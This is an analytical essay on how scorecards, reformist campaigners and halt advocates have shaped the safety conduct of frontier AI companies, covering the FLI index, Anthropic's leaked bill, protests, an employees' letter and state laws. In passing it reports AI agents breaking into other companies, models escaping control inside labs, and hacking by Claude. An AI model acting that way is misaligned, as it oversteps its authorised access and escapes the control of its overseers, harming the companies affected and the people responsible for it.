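Few people have argued at length that scorecards legitimise AI companies. The charge appears mostly in forum comments and asides, often about AI Lab Watch, the site on which Stein-Perlman graded companies. In *Akash's Shortform*, Akash, who writes about AI policy, was grateful to Stein-Perlman for criticising the companies. But Akash suspected that senior people in AI safety liked the site partly because it "doesn't really threaten the interests of labs", least of all those of Anthropic, which had the highest score. Akash thought the community was more welcoming to a critic who rated the companies in ten categories than to one who rejected safety frameworks altogether or wanted to go to policymakers.

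Stein-Perlman replied that senior people had been overwhelmingly positive about the site. He also wished Akash would see the work as evaluation, since noticing what companies do well is often useful and criticism is not automatically good. This is a fair defence of his accuracy, but Akash's complaint was about which questions the community rewards people for asking, and even an accurate scorecard could draw attention away from other questions.

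Another reader of the site was unsure how much credit to give OpenAI and Anthropic for fairly reasonable conduct when their position in the industry was so bad for safety. Both companies depend on selling frontier AI, whereas a large technology company could treat its AI lab as one source of revenue among many. A grader who looks only at practices will miss this difference.

People in the field also use the term "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for when a company talks about safety to make itself or its products look better than they are. A reader of *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* complained that a significant part of the community makes excuses for the big AI companies because it gets money from them or hopes to work there. The reader added that people worried about viruses do not found virology companies to contain them better than their competitors.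 A reviewer on the institute's own panel similarly objected to companies promoting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

Some of the institute's wording is open to the same criticism. The institute announces that three companies received failing grades, which implies that six passed. One of the six, Alibaba Cloud, has published no safety framework and got an F for existential safety.

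*The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) opened by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. The line was ironic, because the article was about a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a girls' school in Iran, and it mentioned Anthropic's C+ grade a few paragraphs later. The experts had rated Anthropic above eight other companies, but none had called it safe. Krishan's phrase shows how easily readers can turn a comparison into an endorsement.

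The charge would be stronger if companies advertised their rank, investors cited it, or recruiters used it to win over hesitant researchers. There is little public sign of any of this. A C+ would not help much in an advertisement, although "ranked first for safety" would. Recruiters could also mention the ranking in conversation without leaving a record, and a researcher choosing between job offers is probably the person it would influence most. The lack of public examples is therefore evidence that companies don't exploit the index heavily, but it is only weak evidence about the index's effect on hiring.

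### Embarrassing the companies and informing governments

Defenders of scorecards answer that the grades embarrass every company. The press coverage mostly supports them. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, described the winter edition as a report card that no technology company would want on its fridge, under a headline about the terrible grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) mentioned Anthropic's first place but put the industry's failure in the headline. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* led with the broken promises. Someone who read only these headlines would not conclude that frontier AI companies were handling safety well.

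Low grades persuade people only if they trust the graders. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Someone who thinks these fears are exaggerated can dismiss the grades as the opinion of a worried panel. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models customers can download and adapt, because those customers add their own safety controls. Mistral's complaint is partly fair, but it doesn't explain an F for governance.

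The other defence is that comparisons help governments. The institute matched its indicators to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to laws in California, New York and Illinois. It also found some gaps that legislators could directly write rules to close. For instance, none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. In such a trial, researchers give some people access to a model and measure how much better they become at a dangerous task. Four companies had published no safety framework.

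Findings like these are useful without any grades. A legislator who wants to require uplift trials needs to know that nobody runs them, not that Anthropic scored 2.66. The overall ranking attracts journalists, and Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. But the ranking is also what is most likely to reassure people. An index that published its findings by domain, with no overall grade, would get less publicity but avoid much of the problem of legitimising what the companies build.

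### Soares's ranking without a passing grade

In October 2023, before its AI Safety Summit, the British government asked seven companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas. Soares ranked six of the responses with help from Matthew Gray, leaving out Inflection, a late addition. Soares put Anthropic first, then OpenAI, with DeepMind well behind, followed by Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Gray thought Anthropic and OpenAI were about equal, and persuaded Soares to move DeepMind above Microsoft.

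Soares judged the companies against two standards. None came close to the first, minimal adequacy. In his view, every policy would impose huge and unnecessary risks on civilisation, and no company could responsibly scale up frontier systems at that time. The second standard was much lower, and amounted to paying lip service to many of the right ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI met it, and Microsoft was borderline.

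He still thought the differences mattered. He welcomed companies naming the conditions under which they would pause, as a first step towards not advancing at all. But he told governments that other measures were more important, such as limits on computing power, monitoring of chips, and panels of independent actuaries whose estimates of the risk each company was creating would help decide whether it could continue.

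*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist, Stein-Perlman and colleagues, assessed the same policies against 42 practices the government had just recommended. It also ranked Anthropic first and Meta last, and found that the companies fell short. A company could have passed this review by adopting the practices it lacked, but under Soares's minimal standard, better paperwork would not have been enough for any of them.

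His ranking therefore avoids the first part of the legitimation charge, that grading implies a frontier company might pass, because he says outright that none can at present. The second part still applies, since Anthropic could have quoted his remark that its policy seemed the best and left out the rest. He could have prevented this only by refusing to compare the companies, but then he could not have told the government that Meta's policy was far worse than Anthropic's. Making that comparison seems worth the risk of a misleading quotation.

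The Future of Life Institute could copy his method by marking where adequate safety begins on its scale. It has written that even the strongest performers remain far from adequate, so the line is somewhere above C+. The letter grades do not show this, because most people who went to an American school read a C+ as a pass.

Gray also raised a problem with every scorecard based on documents. If one company pays up to $15,000 for reports of flaws in its models and another pays up to $20,000, the difference is almost no help in judging which is safer. He thought a useful evaluation would have to include the companies' track records and other statements.

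### An index and a prohibition from the same organisation

The institute that publishes the index also led the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed that call. If all ten information-sharing indicators counted equally, endorsement would add at most 0.07 points to an overall score out of 4.3. Reviewers can weigh the indicators as they like, but Z.ai, whose chief executive signed the call, still got a D for information sharing.

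This is an odd way to treat the institute's main demand. A company could refuse to support the prohibition, continue trying to build superintelligence, and lose less than it would by dropping one letter step in two domains. The institute's recommendations to Anthropic are also reformist. It asks the company to restore its pledge to pause, set measurable danger thresholds, work harder on prevention and tighten its safeguards on military use. Anthropic could do all four and continue training larger models.

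The two projects are compatible, however, because the institute wants to prohibit superintelligence, not AI in general. It can consistently tell companies to build useful tools more carefully and not to build superintelligence. The existential safety grades then measure how badly companies are doing at a task the institute thinks they should not attempt yet. Krueger's place on the panel also suggests that not everyone who wants a moratorium regards grading as a betrayal.

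Tegmark's tone has changed. When the first edition appeared in 2024, he said its purpose was "not to shame anybody", as quoted in *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In 2026 he told Krishan that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" and that voluntary commitments would never have been enough. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, told Krishan that corporate self-governance was inadequate in itself. Both now use the companies' grades as evidence that binding rules are needed, which makes it harder to read the index as a certificate of good conduct, though readers who see only the table will not know this.

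### AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and a guide for buyers

Stein-Perlman announced his site in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024). A reader suggested a simpler version that people could share widely, like the scorecards an Australian animal advocacy group publishes before elections. Stein-Perlman replied that a version designed to attract attention would be costly and involve trade-offs, and he expected someone else to make one. The Future of Life Institute launched its index later that year.

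Stein-Perlman's site showed how much a grade depends on the weights the grader chooses. One reader noticed that a governance category gave 20% of its points for not using non-disparagement agreements and 30% for whistleblower policies, but none for having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. When he relaunched the site in 2025, Stein-Perlman defended its percentages as much better than any available substitute. One of the site's designers thought they mainly helped readers find the interesting parts of a large body of text.

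Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025. That month he wrote in *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) that every American frontier company opposed strong regulation to some degree, and that he thought they were even more hostile to it in private. On his forum profile, he now lists AI Lab Watch as a former project and says he is researching donation opportunities. He followed the September post with advice on political donations and how they affect a person's career. He may have decided that money in politics would do more good than another round of grades, but he has not explained the change there. Because he ran the scorecard alone, its upkeep depended on his continued interest.

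SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, has continued its ratings and updated them in July 2026. It grades only the companies' published safety frameworks. Its four headings follow the steps of ordinary risk management: identifying risks, analysing them against measurable thresholds, reducing them, and making someone responsible. The Future of Life Institute uses these headings for its own safety frameworks domain but leaves the grading to its panel. SaferAI and the institute published assessments on the same day in July 2025, and Perrigo (2025) reported in Time that the studies found "unacceptable" levels of risk management at the leading companies.

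SaferAI rates only companies' policy documents. This partly protects it from the charge of legitimising what they build, because nobody could reasonably take such a rating as a judgment on the whole company. But a company can write an excellent framework and then ignore or weaken it, so these ratings are most useful where a law obliges companies to follow what they have written.

The charge applies much more clearly to a newer kind of ranking. In December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index to help users and decision-makers choose a model. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and whether the refusals survive common tricks. Businesses have good reason to check this before buying, but a company could come top by training a far more powerful model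 with good refusals and no plan for keeping it under control. The index is therefore a stronger example than a C+ from the Future of Life Institute for anyone arguing that safety grades help to sell frontier AI.

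## How companies respond to reformist and abolitionist critics

The Future of Life Institute has made both reformist and abolitionist demands of the same companies. For its safety index, it sent nine of them a survey about their practices, and five answered, according to Axios. For its 2025 statement against superintelligence, it asked the chief executives of the American frontier companies to support a prohibition, and none of them signed. Since both requests came from the institute, the companies' opinion of it is unlikely to explain the difference. The more likely explanation is that the statement required a larger commitment. Answering a survey takes some staff time and gives a company a chance to improve its grade, while signing the statement would have committed an executive to oppose what the company was trying to build.

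The five companies that answered the survey were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, which also took the top five places in the index. Companies that don't answer such surveys may be less careful, but reviewers also have less evidence about them. Tegmark told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first, and that the growing response "shows that they care". The response is weak evidence of that, because answering questions doesn't commit a company to anything. The reviewers also found that all of the five except Z.ai had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds.

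### The leaked bill

Companies have more at stake when their critics can affect a law. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model, but only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

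Most of the published objections were reformist. Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members had introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft was much weaker and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence and could take payment from the companies they checked. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

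Anthropic answered criticism of its draft bill within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also agreed that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever used the power, and thought it was probably time to revisit the damage thresholds, which the draft had copied from California law, but he offered only further discussion on both points.

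Anthropic made a firm promise about who would regulate it but a vague one about how easily the federal government could stop it. Mowshowitz thought Cimino had made marginal fixes for particular complaints without acknowledging the central problem. But even the limited promise was unusual, because the critics had named a specific fault in a specific text and Anthropic had agreed to change it. The critics also had some leverage, because the draft was meant to win votes in Congress and legislators were unlikely to trust a safety bill that safety groups were denouncing.

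Six weeks later Amodei outlined a more ambitious law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed embedded outside evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing. The backlash may have hurried him, but Cimino had already explained that the company was still working out whether its newest ideas on pacing could become legislation, so the outline might have appeared anyway.

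### Amodei's reply to Calvin

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had said the draft made him "viscerally angry". On 19 October he wrote that Anthropic's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the problem, and he gave nine reasons for his doubts about what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei answered him on X two days later. The reply had more than 800,000 views by the time of Constantin's report (2026), *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*.

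Amodei's answers to the nine complaints fell into three groups, according to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing the company's own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before the call to pace the frontier |
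| The new Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to stop alone; a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company | Changes the company needed for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Could have been handled better |

Amodei took responsibility for the last group of mistakes, which were in what Anthropic had told or proposed to Washington. The company had already withdrawn the letter's claim and promised to revise the bill. He conceded nothing on the issues that matter most to someone who thinks the company is going too fast: how much computing power it was buying, how fast it was automating research, and what it had promised to do if its models became dangerous.

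He also listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included supporting SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, refusing to sell to companies controlled from China, and giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. The clearest example was the delay of Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had the first of these models in February 2026 but gave access only to partners working on cyber defence until June, when better safeguards were ready and it released them generally. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz agreed that the nine decisions had been costly, though he thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

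Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treated criticism as worth having when he answered an advocate point by point and admitted error. He wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size were not harshly criticised almost every day. He may also have been writing for recruits and investors, who would have wanted an answer too. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and made its filing to regulators available that same month.

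### Why the race to the top favours reformists

Amodei traced many of his disagreements with Calvin to the "race to the top", the theory that a safety-minded company at the frontier raises its rivals' standards. In Part 2 of his essay, he describes how he thinks this works. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of it. Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

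This is one executive's account of his own success, but some of his critics accept part of it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. The same influence could also weaken those practices. If rivals copy the leader's safeguards to avoid looking worse, they have less reason to keep a promise once the leader has dropped it.

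A reformist who asks Anthropic for better testing is asking for something the theory already recommends, so the company can agree or explain why it is doing something better. An abolitionist asks the company to give up its place at the frontier, where Amodei thinks the strategy works best. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field and calls this a real tension, but he has never resolved it by having Anthropic fall back.

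He therefore deals with the demand for a halt quickly. In Part 2 he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives his reasons in one sentence: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project the next day in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thought the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. He also doubted that a year or two of extra work would be enough to align superintelligence. His proposal answers Amodei's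 point about authoritarian states better than a plain call to stop would, because it covers what to do if China refuses.

### Encode and OpenAI

A year before Amodei's reply, Calvin had received a very different response from OpenAI. In October 2025 he wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one evening that August with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. OpenAI wanted his private communications about the company and material on SB 53, which Encode was campaigning for. Calvin accused OpenAI of using a lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

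Encode had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI over its plan to change from a company under a nonprofit's control into a more conventional business. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended OpenAI's subpoenas as a normal part of litigation and said the company had reason to ask who was funding groups that had joined the dispute. Encode denied that Musk was funding it. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote that the episode didn't seem great, though he said speaking up might be a risk to his career.

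Kwon's explanation accounts for questions about Musk, but much less well for a request about a state safety bill, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. Even if the company's lawyers meant only to be thorough, a small nonprofit still has to pay for its own lawyers, and others who see this may decide not to file a brief next time.

NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas from OpenAI. Some, like Encode and the watchdog group the Midas Project, wanted better governance. Others included the Future of Life Institute and Ekō, which soon afterwards gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence. The targets had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, or OpenAI suspected them of some connection with Musk. Whether they wanted reform or a halt does not seem to have affected its choice. Reformists may be more exposed to subpoenas because they file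 briefs and help write bills, which a company's lawyers can ask about.

Amodei and OpenAI also differ partly in whether they were dealing with allies or opponents. Anthropic supported SB 53, so Encode had been on its side in the biggest state fight of 2025. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that companies are similarly divided over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks.

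### Hunger strikes, arrests and a book

In early September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to stop too.

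DeepMind told reporters in general terms that safety was a priority. Neither company had publicly accepted the strikers' demands when the strikes ended. By the next summer, though, part of what Trazzi had asked for had gained acceptance within the industry. Anthropic had said that it would slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. In a comment published beside *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, DeepMind researcher Stephanie Chan named Hassabis among the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. There is no public evidence that the strikes caused either company to move towards Trazzi's position.

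The protest group Stop AI has blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office, and police have arrested several of its members. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff there to stay indoors after a report that a man once associated with the group had threatened to harm them. Stop AI, which says it is committed to nonviolence, had broken with him. Such incidents give companies a reason to refer protesters to their security teams, and peaceful campaigners then find it harder to get a meeting.

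The best-known replies to MIRI's book came from individual employees. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works at OpenAI, published a personal response on LessWrong soon after the book appeared. He rejected its picture of a single sharp divide between AI that is too weak to be dangerous and AI that nobody can correct, and expected developers to learn from many intermediate systems. Although he disagreed with MIRI's reasoning, he still wanted the option of a slower pace and signed the 2026 letter.

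Company leaders find the book's central claim harder to discuss. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) describes a television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to Jacob Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, a claim Coxon denied almost at once. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to an answer was to suggest that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high.

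Soares is a committed opponent, and one interview is a small sample. Still, the evasion is easy to understand. An executive who says yes will be asked why he is building the technology, and one who says no will contradict what his own colleagues have written. Calvin's list of nine complaints gave Amodei much more to respond to and was more courteous. Amodei said he was a fan of Calvin's investigative work and thought his comments came from "a constructive, honest place", while Soares has called Anthropic's public communications "slimy". Tone, rather than the difference between reformist and abolitionist views, may explain why Calvin got a fuller answer.

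### PauseAI's complaint about Google DeepMind

PauseAI wants a pause in AI development, but its 2025 campaign against DeepMind asked for something the company could do while it continued to build. At a 2024 international summit in Seoul, Google and other companies had promised to test their frontier models for severe risks and to be open about how outsiders were involved. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the safety documentation that normally accompanies a major release, and published a short document some weeks later.

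PauseAI accused DeepMind of breaking its word and asked it to be clear about when its models were tested and who tested them. It did not ask the company to withdraw the model. In June, PauseAI members staged a mock trial outside DeepMind's London offices. At the end of August, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that made the same complaint.

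Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. PauseAI got a factual claim that journalists and legislators could examine, though not an admission. Days later, the hunger strikers outside the same company got a general assurance. The difference fits the idea that specific demands draw specific answers. However, PauseAI also had the support of 60 legislators, coverage in a major magazine and a written promise to cite, while there were only two hunger strikers. A petition for a halt with the same backing might have got a fuller reply than the strikers did.

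The demand was awkward for PauseAI because, if DeepMind had published everything, the campaign would have helped the company look more responsible while it trained a larger model. But the campaign served PauseAI's larger aim either way, because a company that breaks a modest promise about paperwork gives the public a reason to doubt that voluntary promises will ever stop anything dangerous.

### The employees' letter

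Companies came closest to endorsing something abolitionists might recognise when they supported the July 2026 letter from frontier company employees. Mowshowitz reprinted the companies' statements of support in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic linked the letter to its own research on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

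The letter asks only for the tools to slow development and leaves the decision to use them for later, whereas a halt of the kind MIRI proposes would start as soon as governments agreed to it. The letter does not specify what danger would justify using the tools or how much anyone should slow down. It is also about automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research, so a company that develops AI slowly with human researchers might be largely unaffected.

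The vague wording let people with incompatible views sign. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development", and should have the option ready. His colleague Vie McCoy signed but opposed a stop, and promised to fight to keep any pause from lasting forever. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent to have no plan.

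Far more employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* than had signed the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement, which called for a prohibition. Part of the gap must come from the nine months between the two documents, when AI improved a great deal and OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. Employees may also have felt freer to sign the letter because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers in a first-day copy of the list, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. The much smaller number of signatures on the superintelligence statement therefore probably understates how many employees agree with it.

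Halt advocates can reasonably claim some influence on the letter. They had argued for years that no single company could realistically stop on its own, and that only an agreement between companies and governments would work. The letter makes nearly the same argument. McCoy called it the first letter of its sort that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", which suggests a comparison with the earlier ones. By asking for much more, halt advocates may have made a modest request look sensible, but they may equally have made the whole subject look extreme and delayed such a letter. McCoy's remark fits both possibilities.

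There are also simpler explanations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that in June 2026 Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. Anthropic had raised a similar idea the week before. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, a week before the letter appeared. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios. The letter would restrain OpenAI, so the company's part in wording it may help explain why it asked for so little.

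Amodei also did not credit the campaigners when he explained his change of mind. In September he gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace, AI's growing ability to build its successors and the Hugging Face break-in, and mentioned the 2023 pause letter only to dismiss it. An executive has little to gain from crediting people who want to close his company, so this omission does not prove that they had no effect. The break-in probably mattered more than any campaign, but campaigners had spent years explaining what such an incident would mean, and people who had heard the explanation may have reacted faster.

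The letter helps halt advocates more through the tools that pacing would require than through the credit. Governments would need to know who is training what and to check that rivals are keeping to an agreement, and MIRI's "off switch" has the same requirements. If the United States and China built these tools to slow automated research by a few months, they would also have much of what they needed to stop it for longer.

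## What each kind of criticism has changed

Companies can answer a critic or endorse a letter without changing what they do, so their replies are a poor measure of what criticism achieves. Better measures are whether a company or legislature adopted what the critics wanted, whether the change lasted when rivals could gain by doing less, and whether it would have happened without the critics.

Nobody can observe what companies would have done without the criticism, so deciding whether it caused a change takes judgement. Timing helps a little. When a company drops a years-old rule within a week of a journalist exposing it, the exposure probably caused the change. But nobody can separate the causes when a company changes course after a hacking scandal, an election and a street protest in the space of a few months.

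| Case | Who wanted it | Adopted? | Lasted under competition? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Reformists | Yes, by 12 companies | The documents did | Probably, but in a vaguer form |
| Outside testing before release | Reformists | Yes, by the leading companies | Unevenly | In part |
| OpenAI freeing former staff to criticise it, 2024 | Reformists | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
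| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Reformists | Yes, after legislators gave up stronger versions | So far | Some disclosure law, perhaps |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, 2026 | Reformists | Yes, by one company | Too early to say | Probably not |
| Company promises to pause alone | Both | Yes, by four companies | No | Probably not |
| The six-month pause, 2023 | Both | No | – | – |
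| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Abolitionists | No | – | – |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases, 2026 | Both, in part | Yes, by one company | Too early to say | Unclear |

### Safety frameworks and outside testing

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). GovAI counted 11 other companies with such frameworks by early 2026. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since borrowed the idea, with rules under which large developers write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

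Some of this would have happened without reformist critics. The British government was already asking companies for their safety policies in autumn 2023, and 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish frameworks. But METR and Anthropic worked out the design that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities named in advance. Without their work, companies would probably have published something closer to a statement of values.

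The frameworks have changed some behaviour. Anthropic says its own framework led it to build filters against weapons misuse, and reports that some other companies now use similar ones. The frameworks have been much less effective at stopping development or releases. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that even the more detailed ones sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who could decide to halt. They found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

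Outside testing has a similar record. OpenAI let METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, examine early versions of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, then an unusual step. All three leading companies now use outside testers, but competition has shortened the time they get. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days for some models. Testing before release also misses part of the danger, because staff use new models for weeks beforehand, and the escapes of summer 2026 happened inside the companies.

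Companies would probably have accepted some testing anyway, since governments and large customers want evidence that a product is safe. They had much less commercial reason to let outsiders work inside the company. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has embedded METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei notes that a White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry. If other companies follow, this will be a larger gain than another round of pre-release tests, because embedded evaluators can see what a company does with a model months before the public hears of it.

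### METR's look inside Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best example so far of what such access can produce. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks with a clear measure of success. They attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR also concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

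A reformist can fairly call this a success, because an outside body checked Anthropic's account of itself, found it too reassuring, and published a correction. Critics could not have established this from public documents, and Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to pay for criticism of its own reporting.

However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, arguing that the details could help other developers speed up too. The company may well be right, and neither reformists nor abolitionists would want METR to publish details that accelerate AI research. But readers have to trust METR's conclusion, and METR could see the evidence only because Anthropic let it. A law requiring access would mean that reviewers no longer needed the company's permission. Anthropic's policy already partly addresses the problem of trust. When the company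 uses outside reviewers, they have to state publicly whether the redactions in a risk report affect any of their disagreements with it.

The assessment's effect is less clear. Five days after METR published it, Anthropic disclosed in a filing to investors that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated research, and said it was relying more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed. Under the policy as Anthropic rewrote it in February, reaching this threshold means the company must do ambitious security research, keep central logs of its AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and submit its risk reports to outside review, but it does not have to stop development.

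### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

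Altman wrote within a day or so that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within about a week, OpenAI was telling former staff that it released them from the terms, unless the agreement bound both sides. This is the clearest case of criticism causing a change, because the terms had been in place for years and nothing else had happened that week to make the company reconsider them.

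The change also spread. That July an Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained similar terms, and promised not to enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Anthropic later added to its safety policy that a non-disparagement clause in any agreement it offers cannot stop people raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. It retained this commitment in the February rewrite that removed its promise to pause. Not every company has followed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

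Letting former employees speak freely causes a company some embarrassment, but it does not slow its model development or drive customers to a rival. Competition therefore gave companies little reason to break this promise, so its survival is weak evidence about whether they will keep promises that put them at a disadvantage. The promise has still been useful to both reformists and abolitionists, because much of what outsiders know about the companies comes from people who left them.

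### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

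Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and is due to take effect at the start of 2027.

Both laws passed in weaker forms than their sponsors had first wanted. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. After Newsom vetoed it in 2024, its author, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, which is mostly about disclosure. The New York legislature's version of RAISE would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that rule was dropped in negotiations.

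When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened a group of experts. Their report the next year favoured transparency rules, and SB 53 drew on it. California might have passed some disclosure law without any campaign, but the governor probably would not have convened the group if nobody had sent him a stronger bill. The companies' voluntary frameworks also helped, because they gave legislators a working example and made it hard for a company to claim that publishing one was impossible.

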